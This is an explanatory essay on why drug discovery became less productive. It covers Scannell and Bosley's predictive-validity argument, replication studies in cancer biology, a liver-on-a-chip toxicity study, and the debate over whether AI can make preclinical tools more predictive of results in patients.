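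There are reasons to doubt that genetics caused most of the recovery. In Minikel and colleagues' data, 4.8 percent of the pairs then in trials had genetic support, hardly more than the 4.2 percent among those that companies had dropped. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) puts the figure much higher, at about 60 percent of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022, but that count must use a looser standard. Rare diseases also tend to have few existing treatments, so the "better than the Beatles" account would also predict more approvals there. Scannell points out that the newer drugs have fewer eligible patients each, so the recovery looks smaller when counted in patients instead of drugs.

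Approvals have since roughly doubled from their level before 2010, despite bad years such as 2022, when the FDA's main drug centre approved only 37. But spending has also stayed high. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (November 2026) reports that the industry still got less than one new drug per billion dollars in 2018, and says only that cost efficiency "may start to improve". Productivity stopped its long fall around 2010 but has recovered only a little since.

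### The reproducibility crisis

Scannell and Bosley extend the hypothesis to a second problem, the poor reproducibility of published research. In the early 2010s, two drug companies reported that they could not reproduce most of the published research they had hoped to build on. Scientists at Bayer looked at 67 of their own projects and found that their results conflicted with the published ones in almost two-thirds. The conflicts ended most of those projects and delayed the rest. Scientists at Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with six. Neither company released enough detail for outsiders to check its findings.

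The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was a public attempt to do the same thing. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that the team planned to repeat 193 experiments from prominent papers but managed only 50, partly because the papers left out details or the original scientists did not share materials. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85 percent smaller. Forty-six percent of the results passed at least three of the five statistical checks used to judge whether they held up.

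*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, a commentary on the project, uses its results to estimate a rough PPV for prominent cancer papers. Of the 17 completed replication studies, five reproduced important parts of the original paper and six had mixed results. The commentary assumes that half of the mixed ones would hold up, which gives 8 out of 17, or 47 percent. Those eight are 16 percent of the 50 papers the team first selected. This PPV measures whether a finding holds up in the same laboratory system, and one that does can still fail in patients.

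### Why valid tools might also be repeatable ones

Scannell and Bosley used a simulation to connect the loss of valid tools to less repeatable research, even though validity and reliability are different things. Each simulated tool picks up two signals. One reflects how well a candidate works in patients, and the other is specific to the tool, such as a compound's effect on some quirk of mouse biology. The second signal is real and repeatable, but it has nothing to do with patients. The simulation then adds random noise to both signals, and this noise differs from one run to the next.

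If the two signals have strengths *a* and *b*, and the noise has strength 1, then

$$\text{correlation with patients} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+1}} \qquad \text{test-retest correlation} = \frac{a^2+b^2}{a^2+b^2+1}$$

A strong patient signal raises both. The tool-specific signal makes a tool more repeatable and less valid. Here are four tools that combine strong and weak signals:

| Patient signal (*a*) | Tool-specific signal (*b*) | Correlation with patients | Test-retest correlation |
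|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.81 |

All four have an average test-retest correlation of 0.71. If the top two yield their drugs and drop out of use, the remaining two average 0.57. Scannell and Bosley simulated many more tools, with 400 candidates for each, and found the same tendency.

Retiring the valid tools lowers average repeatability only if laboratories keep using noisy ones. If scientists also stopped using the third tool because its results were so erratic, only the fourth would be left, and the average would be 0.81, higher than at the start.

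The simulation establishes a possible mechanism. Showing that it operated would require evidence that experiments used to be more repeatable. The replication projects can't provide that evidence, because the cancer project drew its papers from 2010 to 2012 and nobody ran a matching project on papers from the 1960s.

Noise alone also fails to explain why 92 percent of the repeats gave smaller results than the original experiments. If the originals had been noisy but honestly reported, the repeats should have come out larger about as often as smaller. Something must have favoured large results before publication. *A meta-analysis of threats to valid clinical inference in preclinical research* (Henderson, Demko and colleagues, 2015) found signs of this in animal studies of the cancer drug sunitinib, and estimated that leaving negative results unpublished had inflated the drug's apparent effect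 by 45 percent. None of the researchers reported measuring the tumours without knowing which animals had received the drug.

Small studies make this worse. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose scientists test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true, in studies with 20 percent power and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They will detect 4 of the true effects and get 4 false alarms from the other 80 ideas, so half of their positive findings will be wrong. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, calculated that scientists would get the most career benefit from publications by running many small studies in search of novel results, with 10 to 40 percent power. This too is a calculation about what could happen, but it shows how a reproducibility crisis could arise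 without any change in the tools. Scannell and Bosley's mechanism could add to it, since chance and bias have more influence when the signal is weak.

Fixing these problems would make preclinical research more repeatable, but not necessarily more useful to patients. The first and fourth tools in the table have the same test-retest correlation, yet one of them is nearly worthless. Kannt and Wieland describe a line of drug-resistant cells that scientists used as breast cancer cells in more than 300 studies over two decades, before someone showed that they came from an ovarian cancer. Those laboratories could have reproduced each other's results and still been wrong about which cancer they were studying.

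## How the paper was received, and what it implies for AI

The paper's reviewers asked whether anyone can estimate a tool's predictive validity before years of trials reveal it. In 2016, Scannell and Bosley mostly advised companies to give more weight to the judgement of experienced scientists. They returned to the question in a 2022 follow-up with six colleagues, one of whom had developed a checklist for evaluating animal models.

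Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, because it seems to explain a great deal but is almost impossible to measure directly. Companies don't test rejected candidates in patients, which leaves them with a smaller sample and a narrower range of scores. In the worked example, where the company takes the top 1 in 10,000, all the selected candidates have nearly the same high score. A tool with a correlation of 0.5 across all candidates would therefore show a correlation of only about 0.13 among the selected ones, and a tool at 0.4 would show about 0.10. Telling those two tools apart would take results in patients for about 8,000 drugs, compared with about 500 if the company could test a random sample.

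Scannell and colleagues therefore aim to reduce the uncertainty, since they can't remove it. They suggest assessing a tool under four headings:

- Biological recapitulation, or how closely the tool matches the human disease, including its genetics, its course and its response to known drugs.
- Tests and endpoints, or how closely the doses, timing and measurements match those of a clinical trial.
- Experimental and statistical hygiene, which covers things like randomisation, blinding, sample size and repeatability.
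- Domain of validity, or the diseases, treatments and outcomes for which the tool's results should hold in patients.

Some mouse models of cancer would have scored badly under the first heading. Researchers had engineered mice whose tumours depended on a single overactive gene, and switching off that gene was an effective treatment. In 2010 scientists gave such mice unstable chromosomes, which made their tumours genetically varied, like most advanced human cancers, and the treatment lost most of its benefit.

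For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to adapt the checklist behind the scorecard, then a week or two to apply it to each rodent model. Scannell and colleagues advise against adding up the ratings, because working out how to weight them would require about 70 tools of known quality. They would rather have an expert say "0.7, and probably between 0.4 and 0.8" than "4 out of 5". The expert's estimate is still a guess, and they don't show that tools with good scorecards are better at predicting results in patients.

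Calibration gives stronger evidence. Scientists run a tool on drugs whose effects in people are already known and see how well its scores match those effects. This also helps them choose the threshold and shows which tools duplicate each other. Calibration only works in fields where many drugs have already reached patients, so it helps least with diseases that have no good treatments.

Few companies seem to do even the simpler checks. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 investigator brochures, the documents companies give to doctors who run trials. Fewer than a third justified the choice of animal model, and none compared the chosen model with the alternatives.

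### What a better tool is worth, and to whom

Scannell and colleagues estimate the financial value of validity by treating everything a company does before phase I as a single decision tool. They use the tool's PPV to set the share of good drugs entering trials in a standard financial model of a large company's pipeline, and set the profit per drug so that the pipeline earns an 11 percent return. Raising overall validity by 0.1 then adds tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to the expected value of each phase I candidate, nearly as much as doubling the profit from every approved drug. For comparison, discovery and preclinical work in the model cost about $100 million for each candidate that reaches phase I.

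These figures are probably too high, because one new assay would usually raise the validity of the whole preclinical process by much less than 0.1. The profit figures may also be too high. In a 2026 interview, Scannell said that the industry's recent returns were probably below its cost of capital (Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*).

Even if the figures are right, the inventor of a better tool would collect only a small part of the value. Cancer researchers at drug companies told Scannell that they knew their disease models were poor. But if they paid for a better one, competitors could learn which target it had pointed to as soon as they published early trial results, and make their own drugs against it. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir earned Gilead so much money that it caused a political row, while few politicians have heard of the replicons that made it possible. In March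 2022 the ten largest contract research companies, which run tests and trials for others, were worth about 7.5 percent as much as the ten largest drug companies. (This is a loose comparison, since most of their work has nothing to do with inventing tools.)

Universities don't fill the gap, because checking whether a mouse responds to known drugs as patients do is slow, dull work that rarely leads to a famous paper. Scannell told Lubroth that company scientists seldom admit that their disease models are bad, because they fear that managers will cancel their programmes. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on the same diseases jointly pay for better tools, as far as competition law allows.

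Scannell has a financial interest in this argument. His consultancy sells services to drug companies and investors, and its clients have included firms that sell screening and disease models. In 2022 he declared a job at Unify Pharmaceuticals and share options in Ochre Bio. He co-founded and now runs Etheros, which is developing drugs for neurodegenerative disease, and he advises three companies that combine AI with biological testing. Anyone can check the decision model's mathematics, but the dollar values depend on assumptions that his clients would like to be true. Scannell also co-wrote the 2022 follow-up, the 2025 work with Mellnik and the liver study described next, so none is an independent test of his ideas.

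### A liver on a chip

Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) put several of these ideas into practice in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*. Some of the researchers work for Emulate, which sells the chip. The chip is a piece of flexible polymer with two tiny channels separated by a porous membrane. Human liver cells grow in one channel, and blood-vessel, immune and support cells from the liver grow in the other. Fluid carries the drug past the cells.

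An industry consortium had already published a list of drugs that a new liver test should be able to tell apart, so Ewart and colleagues did not choose all the test drugs themselves. The list included seven pairs of similar molecules, one known to harm the liver and the other much safer. Over 20 weeks they tested 27 drugs on 870 chips, and the scientists who dosed and examined the chips did not know which drug was which. In all seven pairs, the more harmful drug caused damage at a lower multiple of its normal level in human blood.

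In the headline result, the chip caught 13 of 15 toxic drugs (87 percent) and cleared all three safe ones. That result covers only the 18 drugs that the team tested on cells from two donors. The team tested all 27 drugs on cells from one donor, and in those tests the chip caught 17 of 22 toxic drugs and cleared all five safe ones.

Ewart and colleagues also chose the cut-off for these figures after seeing the results, to catch as many toxic drugs as possible without a false alarm. Their first analysis used a cut-off similar to one from earlier research and caught 12 of the 15. The evidence on false alarms is very thin, because a test that wrongly flagged a third of all safe drugs would still clear three out of three about 30 percent of the time.

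Liver spheroids, which are small balls of liver cells, caught only 47 percent of the toxic drugs. But the 27 drugs included eight that spheroids were already known to predict poorly, which biases the comparison against them. All the toxic drugs had also passed animal tests before reaching people. The study therefore suggests what the chip could add to animal tests, but not whether it could replace them.

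The chip correctly flags roughly 87 percent of toxic drugs. In their discussion, Ewart and colleagues wrongly treat this true positive rate as the chip's positive predictive value (PPV), saying that a drug it flags has a roughly 87 percent chance of harming people. If 1 candidate in 10 were toxic and the chip wrongly flagged 1 safe candidate in 10, only about half of the flagged candidates would be toxic.

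To estimate the chip's economic value, Ewart and colleagues start with liver injury, which accounts for 13 percent of the trial failures caused by safety problems. They calculate that catching 87 percent of those failures would keep about 11 percent of the unsafe drugs out of trials and raise the value of a typical pipeline by 2.8 percent. They apply this increase to the industry's spending on small-molecule drugs, 56 percent of about $196 billion, and get roughly $3 billion a year. (The paper prints "$196 m", but the result only follows from billions.) The calculation leaves out any good drugs the chip might wrongly reject. They get a larger figure, $24 billion, by assuming that four more chips, for other kinds of toxicity, would work equally well.

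A gain of 2.8 percent is far smaller than Scannell and colleagues expect from a 0.1 rise in overall validity. The chip addresses one kind of side effect, and most of the uncertainty about a new drug is over whether it will help patients.

### Can AI make the tools more predictive?

Scannell likes to answer excited posts about AI and drugs by joking that he finally understands why drugs cost a hundred times more to discover than in 1950: "Our computers have slowed down." The joke, recorded in Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, restates the puzzle behind Eroom's law, which is that drug discovery became more expensive even as computers became faster. The disagreement about AI is largely over whether it can raise the correlation between a candidate's score and its results in patients, or only the number of candidates that a company can score.

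Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI with data from poor disease models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". The decision model supports this claim if the AI's errors are uncorrelated with outcomes in patients. Suppose a program learns from an assay with a validity of 0.4, and its predictions correlate 0.9 with the assay's results. Under that condition, the program's own validity is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. More data from the same assay could raise it to 0.4 at most.

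But the program is also very cheap to run. If it scores ten million molecules where the assay could test ten thousand, the PPV in the worked example rises from 5 to about 11 percent, slightly more than an assay with a validity of 0.5 would achieve. So a thousandfold increase in quantity can be worthwhile even in Scannell's framework. With a poor assay that has a validity of 0.2, the same increase only raises the PPV from about 1 to 1.6 percent. Both results also assume that the bell curve holds more than five standard deviations from the average, where the program's highest scores may mostly be errors.

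The chemist Andreas Bender has long made a related argument about data. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021) warned that the data available for drug discovery differ in quantity and kind from the data in other fields that use AI. In 2026 Bender led a Perspective article with the same main title in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which Scannell co-authored. The article separates the search for a ligand, a molecule that binds to a protein, from the search for a drug, which has to meet many more requirements.

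One of the Perspective's examples is a statistical analysis that looked for chemical features distinguishing bitter compounds from others. It picked out parts of sugar rings. Natural products are often bitter and often carry sugars, so sugars could be associated with bitterness without causing it. A program that relies on such an association can do well on similar data and fail on a new kind of molecule. One of the Perspective's co-authors wrote in the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter, that "better model performance need not translate into better drug discovery". In this view, a prediction is useful if it changes which experiment a team runs or which weak programme it stops.

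In an essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2023), Scannell predicted that AI would have a modest near-term effect on drug discovery. K.Z. Szalay was more optimistic in another essay in the same volume, arguing that AI could make drugs fail less often in trials. Szalay also said that better prediction of drug safety had helped avert a crash in the industry's productivity.

The decision model supports some optimism about AI, because AI can combine evidence from many sources. If four tools each have a validity of only 0.3 and their scores correlate 0.1 with each other, averaging the scores gives a validity of about 0.53. If the scores correlate 0.8, the average reaches only 0.33. An AI system that drew on tissue samples, genetics and patient records could predict patients' outcomes much better than any one source, provided that the sources go wrong in different ways.

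Scannell agrees that this can work. "The best thing is quality plus quantity," he told Lubroth, citing Noetik, which he believes starts from human data, and Axiom, which predicts toxicity. He joined Etheros for a similar reason. Its type of compound had protected animals in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with conditions ranging from spinal cord injury to a genetic form of motor neurone disease. Scannell calls this "uncorrelated wrongness", because each disease model is unreliable for different reasons. However, the studies came from one neuroscientist's research, so they may share more errors than the range of species suggests.

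### The need for human trials

An AI system needs data on how drugs performed in people to learn which sources to trust. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, bases her argument in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) on this point. She is responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had speculated that once AI designs better drugs, trials would be much faster and might "take one year".

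Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the length of its trial, because even an excellent drug has to be tested in patients, who need time to get better or worse. She also distinguishes large late trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early ones, where scientists learn how the drug and the disease behave. AI in drug development currently learns mostly from data on cells and animals, so she wants many more early trials to provide human data. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. People in the industry told her that this is about twice as fast as in the United States.

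Teslo's main example is osteoporosis. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that after menopause, and the rats' response to drugs predicts patients' response well. About 84 percent of phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases, yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development. Teslo blames the cost of trials. Fractures are rare enough that a trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

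Teslo's osteoporosis example is a problem for anyone who thinks better tools are sufficient, but it also fits Scannell and Bosley's exhaustion hypothesis. Osteoporosis already has effective off-patent drugs, such as alendronate, and a new drug has to compete with them. Cheap generics and expensive trials probably both keep companies away, and the example doesn't separate their effects.

Teslo also cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept early signs of benefit instead of survival data for most blood cancer drugs, which makes the trials shorter. If this explains the difference, companies would still concentrate on diseases with quick trials even if AI improved drug candidates for every disease.

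### The clinical record so far

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of drugs from companies founded around AI succeeded in phase I. According to the economics publication ProMarket, the sample was about two dozen molecules, and the usual phase I success rate is about half. In phase II, about 40 percent of the AI-derived drugs succeeded, roughly the same rate as for other drugs.

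The phase II result matters more for the dispute, because phase I mainly tests safety. A high success rate in phase I suggests that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties. If AI had also made early tools much better at predicting efficacy, more drugs should pass phase II. Faster discovery is weak evidence of better prediction, because a company that reaches phase II in half the time may only find out sooner that its drug doesn't work.

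The phase I result could still be valuable. If 85 percent of drugs pass phase I and 40 percent of those pass phase II, 34 percent pass both, compared with 20 percent at the usual rates. But "success" in such figures often means that the company moved the drug to the next phase, and a young company with only one or two drugs has strong reasons to advance them. AI-derived drugs can also fail on safety. The software company Schrödinger stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths linked to the treatment, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

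No AI-designed drug had won approval by October 2025, when Science Friday's *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* (2025) discussed the field's slow progress. IntuitionLabs quotes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on rentosertib, an AI-derived drug for lung fibrosis, as saying that AI-discovered drugs had failed phase II at rates similar to those of other drugs and that none had completed phase III. ProMarket says the first are only now reaching phase III.

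The phase II figure is too uncertain to show that AI has failed to help. If ten drugs had completed phase II and four had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. It would take about 85 completed programmes to have a good chance of distinguishing a 55 percent success rate from a 40 percent one. Even a clear rise in the success rate could have causes other than AI, such as companies choosing targets that had already worked in patients.
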